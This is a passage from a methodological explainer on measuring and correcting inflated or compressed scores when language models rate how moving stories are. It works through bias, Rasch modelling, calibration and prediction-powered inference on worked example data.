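A judge that gives nearly every story a 5 resembles the second case, so rating stories in groups might well lower its scores. Nobody seems to have tested this against a reader panel. One drawback is that a story's score would depend on the other stories in its group. A fairly moving story could get a 5 beside four dull ones but a 3 beside four very moving ones. Putting each story in several random groups and averaging its scores would reduce this problem.

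### Comparison in pairs

The model can also compare two stories and choose the more moving one. Suppose its separate scores equal the readers' scores plus a constant offset b:

> model's score for A − model's score for B = (A + b) − (B + b) = A − B

A model that overrates every story by the same amount can still choose correctly between them, because the offset cancels. A narrow spread of scores also matters less, as long as the order is right.

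The absolute level cancels along with the offset. If readers give two stories 1.5 and 2, the difference is the same as for two stories that they give 4 and 4.5. Collecting more comparisons does not help. The usual way to turn them into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each story a strength s and assumes that

> probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Adding 10 to every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the strengths can rank a whole collection of stories but can't be used to tell whether any of them moves readers. That would require readers to rate at least some of the stories.

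Biases that affect the two stories differently do not cancel either. If a model mistakes the emotion a story expresses for the emotion it evokes in readers, it may choose the Martin passage over a quiet story that makes readers cry.

Separate scores often fail to distinguish two texts. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language models scored pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 5, one answer at a time. Llama 70B scored GPT-4's preferred answer higher in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%, with ties counted as failures. Asking the models to choose between two answers would avoid ties, but the study does not show that their choices would match readers' preferences better, because it used only GPT-4's preferences.

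Pairwise choices can also be unstable. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which leading models' preferences were inconsistent in roughly a quarter of difficult cases. Models sometimes favour an answer because of its position, so researchers should present each pair in both orders.

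## How can rating inflation be detected?

To detect rating inflation, researchers have readers and a model score the same stories on the same question, then subtract the readers' mean score from the model's score for each story. The average difference is the signed bias. Researchers also need to estimate how much of this bias could come from the particular stories and readers they used, and check whether the model overrates all stories equally or mainly the weak ones.

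The same steps detect scores that are too low, which are common. Eleven of the 12 models that Sunkavalli tested scored the Brazilian essays lower than people had. The other, Llama-3.3-70B, scored them higher by 30 points out of 1,000, but it scored four sets of English essays lower than people had.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose four readers rate how moving five stories are, from 1 to 5. A model gets the same question and the same description of each point on the scale, and it rates each story in five separate runs.

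| | Story A | Story B | Story C | Story D | Story E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Reader 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Reader 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Reader 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Readers' mean | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Model's mean | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Difference | +1.6 | +1.5 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

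The signed bias is +1.0. The model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.32 and the readers' means have one of 0.79, so the spread ratio is 0.4. The correlation is 0.9.

The model and the readers must score the same stories. If the readers had scored only A, B and C and the model only C, D and E, their means would be 2.5 and 4.13. The gap of 1.63 would exceed the model's bias on either set of three, because the model scored the more moving stories. This is why the scores that Li and colleagues report for Claude Opus 5 and for readers of suspense stories can't be subtracted from each other.

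Having every reader score every story also helps. Reader 4 is strict, and if she had read only Story A, its low mean would partly reflect her strictness. When she reads all five, she lowers every mean by about the same amount. If the collection is too large for that, researchers can give readers overlapping sets of stories.

Adding readers is more valuable than running the model more times. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the 12 models gave sufficiently consistent scores after one run, and the other three did after two. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed the mean score of each of the 11 models tested by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

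*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends that researchers report what share of the texts a model scored and how they treated those it declined to judge. This matters because if a model refuses to score the most harrowing stories, its bias on the rest may differ from its bias on the whole collection.

### How certain is the bias?

The model's bias would have been different with other stories. The five differences have a standard deviation of 0.52, and dividing this by √5 gives a standard error of 0.23. If we treat the readers as fixed, the 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from 0.35 to 1.65.

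But the bias also depends on which readers the model is compared with. It is +0.2 against Reader 1 and +1.8 against Reader 4. The four readers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.67, which gives a standard error of 0.67/√4 = 0.34. Adding more stories wouldn't reduce this uncertainty.

The model scored the stories one point too high on a five-point scale. The two standard errors combine to roughly √(0.23² + 0.34²), or 0.41. With so few stories and readers, a 95% interval for the bias extends about two and a half standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 0 to 2, and the data can barely rule out a bias of zero.

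For larger data sets, researchers can estimate the interval by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the data they already have:

1. Draw as many stories as there are in the data, at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw as many readers in the same way, and use those same readers for every story.
3. Calculate the signed bias for this new sample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

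One draw might contain Story A twice and Stories C, D and E once each, with Reader 1 twice and Readers 3 and 4 once each. The readers' mean is then 3.10, the model's mean is 3.92 and the bias is 0.82. With only four readers, bootstrapping would make the interval too narrow, so it can't replace a larger panel.

Resampling readers as well as texts can change a conclusion. In LitArc-Bench, Su and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6-sol followed segment-to-segment changes in readers' arousal better than the dictionary-based predictor described earlier. The model's correlation with readers was 0.22 higher, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.44 when they resampled only the texts. When they resampled the readers too, the interval widened to −0.07 to 0.52, which includes zero.

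Su and colleagues never treated the seven segments of an excerpt as separate texts. Their 39 excerpts contain 273 segments, but a model that misjudges the mood of an excerpt will probably misjudge several of its segments. If the errors on any two segments of the same excerpt have a correlation of ρ, then

> effective number of segments = 273 / (1 + 6ρ)

With a ρ of 0.5, the 273 segments provide as much information about the average bias as 68 independent ones. A researcher who treated all 273 as independent would calculate a standard error half as large as it should be.

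### A non-significant difference is not agreement

If the interval for a model's bias includes zero, the model may agree with readers. But the study may also have been too small to detect a bias, or the model may have overrated half the stories and underrated the other half.

In a classic example from medicine, Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people, the two meters' readings had a correlation of 0.94, and the average difference between them was small, at −2.1 litres per minute (95% confidence interval −22.0 to 17.8). But the differences for individual people had a standard deviation of 38.8 litres per minute.

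Bland and Altman therefore calculated *limits of agreement*, the mean difference plus and minus two standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall between these limits. For the meters, the limits were −79.7 and 75.5, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical use. For the five stories, they are 1.0 ± 2 × 0.52, or −0.05 and 2.05. The model's score for another story could be anywhere from about right to about two points too high.

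To show that a model has no important bias, researchers should decide in advance how large a bias would matter. If they choose 0.25 points, they can conclude that the bias is negligible only if the whole confidence interval for the bias lies between −0.25 and 0.25. The usual version of this *equivalence test* uses a 90% interval.

Sunkavalli used an equivalence test to check whether newer versions of a model agreed with human scores as well as older ones did. He had set an equivalence margin of 0.02 on a measure of agreement whose maximum is 1. The interval for the change in agreement from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 was −0.013 to 0.030. Because this interval includes zero but extends past 0.02, the data show neither a change nor equivalence.

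### Splitting the error into three parts

The *mean squared error* combines all the model's errors in one number. The squared differences for the five stories are 2.56, 2.25, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.16, and their mean is 1.22. Researchers can split this number into the parts due to the model's level, its spread and its ordering of the stories.

For any set of numbers, the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Applied to the differences between the model and the readers, this gives

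> mean squared error = bias² + variance of the differences

The variance of a difference depends on the two standard deviations, s_M for the model and s_R for the readers, and on their correlation r:

> variance of the differences = s_M² + s_R² − 2 r s_M s_R

Subtracting 2 s_M s_R and adding it back turns the first part into a square:

> variance of the differences = (s_M − s_R)² + 2 s_M s_R (1 − r)

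The mean squared error is therefore the sum of three parts. The sum is exact only if each standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of stories, rather than by that number minus one. This gives standard deviations of 0.283 for the model and 0.707 for the readers, and the spread ratio is still 0.4.

| Part of the error | Calculation | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
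| Squared bias | 1.0² | 1.00 | 82% |
| Difference in spread | (0.283 − 0.707)² | 0.18 | 15% |
| Imperfect correlation | 2 × 0.283 × 0.707 × (1 − 0.9) | 0.04 | 3% |
| Total | | 1.22 | 100% |

*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this split holds for any set of predictions. The split is older than language models. The documentation for metrica, a software package for checking predictions, credits the spread term to a 2000 paper in an agronomy journal.

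Most of this model's error comes from scoring every story too high, and very little from putting the stories in the wrong order. Another model could have the same total error with the right average score but scores that are almost unrelated to how much each story moves readers, and that error would be much harder to correct.

### Why correlation is not enough

The correlation of 0.9 depends only on the smallest of the three parts. Neither a constant offset nor a narrow spread lowers a correlation, so a researcher who reported only the 0.9 would conclude that this model was an excellent judge.

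*Lin's concordance coefficient*, which the statistician Lawrence Lin introduced in 1989, lowers the correlation when the two sets of scores differ in level or spread:

> concordance = 2 r s_M s_R / (s_M² + s_R² + bias²)

For the five stories, the concordance is 0.36 / (0.08 + 0.50 + 1.00), or 0.23. If the bias were zero, it would be 0.62. If the model's ratings also had the same spread as the readers' ratings, it would be 0.9, the same as the correlation. It reaches 1 only if the model's rating for each story equals the readers' mean rating for that story.

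In LitArc-Bench, valence ratings from Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro correlated about equally well with readers' ratings, with medians of 0.636 and 0.629. Median concordance was much lower and differed more between the models, at 0.318 for Claude and 0.210 for DeepSeek. Claude's ratings were typically 1.02 points from the readers' mean on the nine-point scale, and DeepSeek's were typically 1.36 points from it.

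Concordance cannot replace the signed bias, because it would also be 0.23 for a model that scored the five stories a point too low. Like correlation, it is usually higher when the stories differ more from one another. Bland and Altman's meters had a correlation of 0.94 across all 17 people, but 0.88 among those with low readings and 0.90 among those with high ones. The correlations were lower within each group because the people in it were more alike, not because the meters were less accurate. Two studies can therefore report different coefficients for the same model because one used more varied stories.

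### Which stories does the model overrate?

A constant bias would raise every story's score by the same amount. To check for this, Bland and Altman recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two measurements. These are the points for the five stories:

| | Story A | Story B | Story C | Story D | Story E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of readers and model (horizontal) | 2.80 | 3.25 | 3.40 | 3.85 | 4.20 |
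| Model minus readers (vertical) | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The points on the plot fall by about 0.9 for each unit along the horizontal axis, so the model greatly overrates the least moving stories and is nearly right about the most moving one. A constant bias would produce a flat band of points. The fitted line slopes down whenever the model's scores vary less than the readers' means. As explained earlier, disagreement within small panels makes those means vary more than they should, so a slight slope may come from disagreement among readers.

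Bland and Altman call it a mistake to plot the difference against the readers' score alone, even though that score is the standard for comparison, because the difference is related to either score taken separately. Suppose a model has no bias and the same spread as the readers, but a correlation with them of only 0.5. The fitted line would still fall by half a point for every one-point increase in the readers' score. Stories with the highest reader scores are there partly because their readers happened to be generous, which does not raise the model's scores.

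In Sunkavalli's results, the models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays an average of 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. This looks like severe compression, but some of it may come from sorting the essays by the same human scores used for the comparison. Each English essay had two human scores, so he sorted by one and compared the models with the other. The compression remained in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one, and reversed in the set of long narratives.

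The share of scores at the top of the scale helps explain why a model's scores are compressed. It should be calculated from individual readers' scores and individual runs, because a mean is 5 only if every score is 5. Suppose the model's 25 scores for the five stories were three 3s, nineteen 4s and three 5s, which is consistent with its means. Only 12% of its scores are 5s, compared with 5% of the readers' scores, so there is no ceiling effect. But 88% are at least a 4, compared with 30% for the readers. The model could have scored Story E above the others but usually gave it a 4. By contrast, Llama's scores for the AI-written stories in Tutone and colleagues' experiment had a clear ceiling effect.

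### Is emotion special?

Researchers can check whether a model overrates emotion in particular by calculating the emotion gap for each story. Suppose the same readers and model also score the five stories for coherence.

| | Story A | Story B | Story C | Story D | Story E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, coherence | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Model, coherence | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
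| Bias on coherence | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Bias on emotion | +1.6 | +1.5 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Emotion gap | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

Subtracting one criterion's bias from the other's within each story makes the comparison more precise, because errors shared by both criteria cancel. The model overrated Stories A and B on both criteria, for example. The standard error of the gap across stories is 0.10, but it would be 0.27 if a researcher treated the two biases as unrelated. With these readers, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.11 to 0.69. A bootstrap would again have to resample the readers too, although the effect of a reader who is strict about everything now cancels.

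Even a gap clearly above zero doesn't prove that the model inflates emotion ratings in particular. For each extra point that readers gave a story for emotion, the model gave only 0.36 points more on average. If it compresses differences between criteria in the same way, its bias should shrink by 0.64 points for each point that readers' scores rise. Readers scored coherence 0.6 points higher than emotion, so compression alone would produce a gap of 0.64 × 0.6, or 0.38 points, which is nearly all of the 0.4-point gap. A better comparison would use a criterion that readers scored about the same as emotion on average. In HANNA, for example, readers' average scores for surprise and empathy were close.

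### The many-facet Rasch model

Signed bias becomes harder to interpret when readers score different stories or when many scores are near the end of the scale. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which educational researchers use to compare examiners, deals with both problems. It is a statistical formula, not a language model, and it predicts how likely a rater is to give one score rather than the score just below it:

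> log (probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

- θ describes the text. If the scale measures how moving stories are, a more moving story has a higher θ.
- δ describes the criterion. It is higher for criteria on which high scores are harder to get.
- α is the rater's severity. A strict rater has a high α and a generous one a low α.
- τ_k describes the step from score k − 1 up to score k. If raters hesitate to give a 5, the last step is high.

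For example, suppose a story has a θ of 1, a criterion has a δ of 0.2, and the step from 3 to 4 is 0.5. For a generous rater with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.5, or 0.8, so a 4 is e^0.8, or 2.2, times as likely as a 3. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, it is −0.2, so a 4 is only 0.8 times as likely as a 3.

If the four steps are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the generous rater would give this story 4.1 on average and the strict one 3.3. For a very moving story with a θ of 3, their averages would be 4.8 and 4.6. The gap shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.2. The signed bias would therefore suggest that the generous rater was more accurate about very moving stories, although the difference in severity is 1 in both cases.

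When every rater scores every story, a higher total score indicates a less severe rater. In the invented data, the readers' totals are 19, 16, 14 and 11, and the model's average total per run is 20, so the model is less severe than even the most generous reader.

However, a single severity cannot fully describe this model, because it was far too generous to Story A but hardly too generous to Story E. Researchers can find such problems by subtracting the formula's predicted score from the score the rater gave. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* for 1,600 news summaries that eight people and 17 small language models had scored from 1 to 5. The formula estimated the summaries' quality from people's scores and separately from models' scores, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.37. The sizes of the prediction errors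 for each summary and criterion had a correlation of only 0.15, so the scores that were hard to predict for people were mostly not the ones that were hard to predict for models.

Cong and colleagues fitted the formula separately to people and models, which suited their question but would not detect inflation. Adding 1 to every θ and every α leaves the predictions unchanged, so each fit has its own arbitrary zero. Researchers can compare the severity of models and readers only if they fit all the ratings together or fix the text and criterion terms at the values estimated from readers.

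### Nine models rating hate speech

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fixed the terms in this way to compare nine language models with people as raters of hate speech. It used social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was negative to whether it called for genocide. The comparison of severity used 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people.

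All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, which on this scale means that they more readily described comments as hateful and so tended to give higher scores. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, the model family and size that Tutone and colleagues used to judge stories. For the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent scores were about three times GPT-5.4's.

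In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52), which put them closer to the typical person. But severity also depended on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the next score up fell by almost half. When they asked each question separately, MiniMax M2.5's severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03.

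Each step up the scale should be harder than the last, but some of the steps were also out of order. If the step from 3 to 4 is easier than the step from 2 to 3, then 3 is never the most likely score for any text, and the raters are in effect using a shorter scale. For the models, the steps had no consistent order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models still agreed well with one another about violence (0.76, where 1 is perfect), so high agreement doesn't prove that a scale works. People had trouble with the genocide scale too, and the collection's creators had already reduced it to two answers.

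Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each pairing of model and question to see whether the models were unusually generous on particular questions. All nine models were less severe on the overall question about hate speech than their general severity predicted. They were mostly more severe on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For instance, 65% of people described a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language as dehumanising, but 22% of the models' answers did. In a study of stories, the term for emotion would measure the emotion gap. A negative value would mean that the model was more generous about emotion than about the other criteria.

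### Using the Rasch model for stories

The method behind the hate-speech results could show whether models overrate emotion in stories, though the results themselves cannot. The method would need several changes, starting with the text term. The formula gives each text a single θ for all criteria, which makes sense if the questions all measure degrees of hatefulness, but a story can be coherent without moving anyone. Researchers could fit emotion separately, or write several questions that measure only how moving a story is, such as whether readers cared what happened to a character, felt sad or happy for them, or cried.

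Valence would be a poor choice of scale, because a rater who found every tragedy devastating would look severe.

Panels would also have to be larger, or the analysis would have to account for their small size. Fixing θ treats it as known exactly, which is reasonable with more than 200 ratings per comment but not with HANNA's three per story. With small panels, fitting the readers' and models' ratings together would make the estimate of the model's severity reflect the uncertainty about each story.

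Finally, readers of stories differ in taste as well as strictness. Someone who is generous to war stories but bored by romances has no single level of strictness, and the formula would count much of that preference as random error. If a collection contains mostly war stories and the panel likes them, the model will look stricter than it would with other readers.

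## How can model scores be corrected with human ratings?

Researchers can correct a model's scores by having readers rate some of the stories, comparing those ratings with the model's scores, and adjusting the scores of the rest. The right method depends on the aim. An editor choosing between stories needs a more accurate score for each one, which is possible only if the model's scores already partly reflect which stories move readers. A researcher who wants to know how moving a collection is on average needs only an accurate mean, which readers' ratings of a random sample can provide even if the model can hardly tell which stories are more moving.

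### A better score for each story

In the five-story example, the readers' means averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 0.707, and the model's scores averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 0.283. The correlation was 0.9. Three simple corrections use these figures:

> subtracting the bias: corrected score = model's score − 1
>
> matching mean and spread: corrected score = 3 + 2.5 × (model's score − 4)
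>
> regression: corrected score = 3 + 2.25 × (model's score − 4)

The 2.5 is the readers' standard deviation divided by the model's. Multiplying it by the correlation gives the regression slope of 2.25.

| | Story A | Story B | Story C | Story D | Story E | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' mean | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | – |
| Model, uncorrected | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 1.22 |
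| Bias subtracted | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.22 |
| Mean and spread matched | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.10 |
| Regression | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.55 | 3.45 | 3.9 | 0.095 |

Subtracting the bias removes the largest part of the error, the squared bias of 1.00. Matching the spread as well removes the 0.18 caused by the model's narrow range. But stretching the scores also enlarges the model's mistakes about the order of the stories, raising that part of the error from 0.04 to 0.10. Regression limits this increase by stretching the scores a little less, to 0.9 times the spread of the readers' means. No other straight-line correction gives a smaller squared error on these five stories.

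None of the three corrections changes the order of the model's scores, so Story B still scores higher than Story C, even though readers found C more moving.

An editor who accepts every story with a score of at least 4 would accept only Story E, whether using the readers' scores or the scores corrected by matching the spread. Regression gives Story E a 3.9, which is a very good estimate, but the editor would then accept nothing. Matching is therefore better when the number of stories above a cut-off matters, and regression is better when each score should be as close as possible to the one readers would give. Subtracting the bias is safest when readers have rated only a few stories, because it requires estimating only one number.

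Matching spreads the model's scores too widely when the panel is small, because the means of small panels vary more than the true averages do. In the earlier example, with a variance of 0.5 between stories and 1.2 between readers, the means of three readers had a standard deviation of 0.95, while the true averages had one of 0.71. Matching the model's scores to 0.95 would make their spread a third too large. Regression avoids this problem because noise in the readers' means raises their standard deviation but lowers the correlation in proportion, so the slope stays the same on average.

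Both methods can also produce scores outside the rating scale. If the model gave a sixth story a 5, regression would change it to 5.25 and matching to 5.5, so researchers should cap the results at 5.

### When the relation is not a straight line

A model might give a 4 to every story that readers score between 2 and 3.5, then distinguish well among the best ones. No straight line describes this, but isotonic regression, which Inoshita and colleagues used to correct emotion labels, can. It works like this:

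1. Put the stories in order of the model's scores. Here the order is A, C, B, D, E, and the readers' means in that order are 2.0, 3.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0.
2. Look for a place where the readers' means fall. They fall from 3.0 to 2.5 between Story C and Story B.
3. Replace the means on both sides of the fall with their average, which is 2.75. Repeat until no falls remain.

The corrected scores are 2.0 for Story A, 2.75 for both C and B, 3.5 for D and 4.0 for E. Their mean still matches the readers' mean of 3, because averaging neighbours doesn't change the total. For a new story, researchers can interpolate between the corrected scores of the two stories whose model scores are closest on either side. If the new story's model score is outside the range of the calibration set (the stories that both readers and the model have scored), it gets the corrected score at the nearer end of that range.

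The correction can also use information besides the model's score. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, corrected one model's ratings of chatbot answers and added the length of each answer as a second predictor, because models often favour long answers. The corrected averages put pairs of chatbot systems in the right order 94.4% of the time with length included and 91.8% without it. For stories, a measure of expressed emotion might be a useful second predictor. If a model overrates the Martin passage because Martin howls so much, a correction that accounts for the howling could lower that story's score without lowering the score of a restrained one.

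### Checking the correction on other stories

Isotonic regression reduces the mean squared error on the five stories to 0.025, far below the other methods. But it has almost as many adjustable values as there are stories. A fairer test is to leave out one story, fit the correction to the other four, predict the readers' mean rating for the missing story, and repeat this for all five.

| Correction | Error on the stories used for fitting | Error on the stories left out |
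|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Bias subtracted | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Mean and spread matched | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Regression | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.39 |

The method with the smallest error in the first column has the largest error of the four corrections in the second. Regression also loses its narrow lead over matching, though five stories are too few to choose between those two. With several hundred stories, the errors in the two columns would be much closer, and isotonic regression would have a fair chance of being the most accurate. Researchers with that many stories can divide them into fifths and rotate which fifths they use to fit the correction and which to test it, as Inoshita and colleagues did.

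### Full marks cannot be undone

A correction that uses only the model's score gives two stories with the same score the same corrected score. Rescaling therefore cannot distinguish between the AI-written stories that Llama gave full marks in Tutone and colleagues' experiment.

To separate the stories, researchers need new information, which they could get by asking the model to compare the stories in pairs or by having people read them. The correction described next, which adjusts the average, works even if the model cannot separate the stories, but in that case the model's scores do not improve the estimate.

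### A correct average for a collection

Suppose a magazine has thousands of stories and wants to know how moving readers would find them on average. For any set of stories that both the model and readers have scored,

> readers' average = model's average + average of (readers' score − model's score)

The magazine cannot calculate this for its whole collection, because readers have not scored most of it. But the model can score a large sample of the stories, and a smaller random sample that readers also score is enough to estimate the last term:

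> estimate = model's average on many stories + average difference on the calibration set

If the model's ratings average 4.05 on 1,000 stories, and readers rate the calibration stories an average of 0.98 points lower than the model does, the corrected estimate is 4.05 − 0.98 = 3.07. Inflation in the model's ratings doesn't bias the estimate, because it raises the model's average and the amount subtracted equally, on average.

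In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) gave this method its current name and extended it from averages to other statistics, such as medians and regression coefficients. The version for averages is much older, as they acknowledge, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator.

The uncertainty comes from two separate samples, so their variances add up:

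> standard error = √(variance of model's scores / number of model-scored stories + variance of differences / number of calibration stories)

In the five-story example, the variance is 0.08 for the model's scores, 0.5 for the readers' mean scores, and 0.22 for the differences between the two. If these variances also hold in the magazine's collection, 1,000 model-scored stories and 100 calibration stories give a standard error of √(0.08/1,000 + 0.22/100), or 0.048. The readers' scores for the 100 calibration stories alone would give √(0.5/100), or 0.071. Without the model, readers would need to score about 219 stories to reach 0.048.

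Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Even if the model scored an unlimited number of stories, the standard error would fall only to 0.047.

### When the model's scores make the estimate worse

Adding the model helps only if the differences vary less than the readers' scores do. By the earlier formula for the variance of the differences, a model that scores far more stories than readers do helps if

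> spread ratio < 2 × correlation

The spread ratio in the example is 0.4 and twice the correlation is 1.8, so the condition holds easily. In Tutone and colleagues' experiment, Llama's usefulness scores varied more than readers' scores and hardly correlated with them. Using Llama's scores would almost certainly have made the estimate less precise than one based on the readers' scores alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the model's scores an adjustable weight w:

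> estimate = readers' average on the calibration set + w × (model's average on many stories − model's average on the calibration set)

With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the readers' scores, and with a weight of 1, it matches the original method's. The data determine the best weight, which is close to 0 for a model whose scores are unrelated to readers' scores.

For a model whose scores span a narrow range, the best weight can be above 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for yes-or-no judgments that also works for average scores. It multiplies the regression slope by the share of all stories that only the model has scored. In the example, the weight is 2.25 × 1,000/1,100, or about 2.05, and the standard error falls from 0.048 to 0.036. That is as precise as having readers score about 380 stories. When the model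 scores one sample slightly higher than another, readers' scores would probably differ by about twice as much, and the weight makes up for this. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that restricts the weight to between 0 and 1, which would miss this gain.

The weight is an estimate, so it can be inaccurate when readers have scored only a few stories. Song and colleagues cite a proof that, for data that follow a bell curve, the method improves on the readers' scores alone only if the correlation is greater than 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of calibration stories. This threshold is 0.10 for 100 stories and 0.35 for ten.

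If a correction assumes the wrong shape for the relation between model scores and human ratings, the estimated average is less precise but not biased. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that gave whole-number ratings while the true quality varied continuously. When the relation between the two was a straight line, simple and flexible corrections were equally precise. When it was curved, flexible corrections gave narrower intervals, but the intervals from simple corrections still contained the true average as often as they should.

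Real model judges may save much less human work than the five-story example suggests. Chen and colleagues also used people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a tenth of the human choices, 41 to 49 per comparison, as the calibration set. The weighted method gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide for how often people preferred Claude. A simple interval from the calibration choices alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing, because they agreed with people too rarely.

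### What the correction requires

The calibration stories must be a random sample of the collection. In the five-story data, the model's scores exceed readers' scores by an average of 1.55 points on Stories A and B but only 0.55 on Stories D and E. If a magazine asked readers to score only its published stories, which are presumably more moving, it would subtract too little and overestimate how moving the rest are, and scoring more stories with the model would not correct this error.

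The calibration stories must also be new to whatever produced the scores. Song and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that predicted house prices from satellite images. When they used the same houses to train the program and to correct its predictions, the errors looked smaller than they were and the confidence intervals were too narrow. The same problem could arise with a public collection such as HANNA if the language model's training texts included the readers' ratings. Trying 20 prompts on the calibration stories and keeping the best one causes a milder version of the problem.

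The same problem arises when researchers fit a regression or isotonic correction and then estimate the remaining error on the same stories. They can avoid it with the rotation described earlier, which calculates each story's difference using a correction fitted to other stories.

The confidence interval must also include the uncertainty in the correction. Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 chatbot requests, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and the far more expensive GPT-5 in place of human raters. Their results therefore show how well the statistical method works, not how well either model predicts people. In 50 repetitions, nominal 95% intervals from the raw scores never contained the true average. When they corrected the scores but treated the correction as exact, the intervals contained it only 15% to 52% of the time. This rose to about 95% when they resampled the data thousands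 of times, refitted the correction each time and adjusted for the remaining error.

None of these methods removes a bias that the readers share. The standard error of 0.048 holds only if each story has its own readers, drawn at random from the public. If the same four people scored all 100 calibration stories, and their strictness varied as much as in the five-story example, the choice of readers alone would add a standard error of 0.34. The model's scores cannot reduce this error, because the method adjusts them to match these four readers' level.

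### Yes-or-no judgments

Some studies ask a simpler question: did this story move readers? The readers' answer might be "yes" if most of the panel said so. The model can make two kinds of error. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of unmoving stories that it calls moving, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of moving stories that it calls unmoving. The share of stories that the model calls moving is then

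> observed share = true share × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

> true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. One of their examples is a judge with a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 10%. If this judge rated 60% of stories as moving, the true share would be (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3 − 0.1), or 50%.

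The same judge can overestimate one collection and underestimate another. The table shows what it would do, on average, with 100 stories.

| Stories that moved readers | Wrongly called moving | Wrongly called unmoving | Total called moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 2 | 42 |
| 50 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
| 90 | 3 | 9 | 84 |

When a collection is weak, the judge mostly errs by rating unmoving stories as moving, but when it is strong, there are few unmoving stories to misjudge and more moving ones to miss. If the judge is three times as likely to misjudge an unmoving story as a moving one, the two errors balance when 75% of the stories are moving. Above 75%, the judge counts too few moving stories. A positive bias on one collection therefore doesn't guarantee a positive bias on a better one.

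### When the yes-or-no correction is too uncertain

The correction divides by 1 minus both error rates, which magnifies every uncertainty in the numbers above the line. Suppose readers judge 200 stories, of which 100 turn out to be moving and 100 unmoving, and the researchers use them to estimate the two error rates of Lee and colleagues' example judge. The judge then calls 60% of 1,000 other stories moving. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the standard error of the corrected share is

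> √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000 + 0.5² × 0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.5² × 0.1 × 0.9/100) / 0.6 = 0.052

If the same readers had simply judged 200 randomly chosen stories, with no model involved, the standard error would have been √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 0.035, so using the model makes the estimate less precise in this case.

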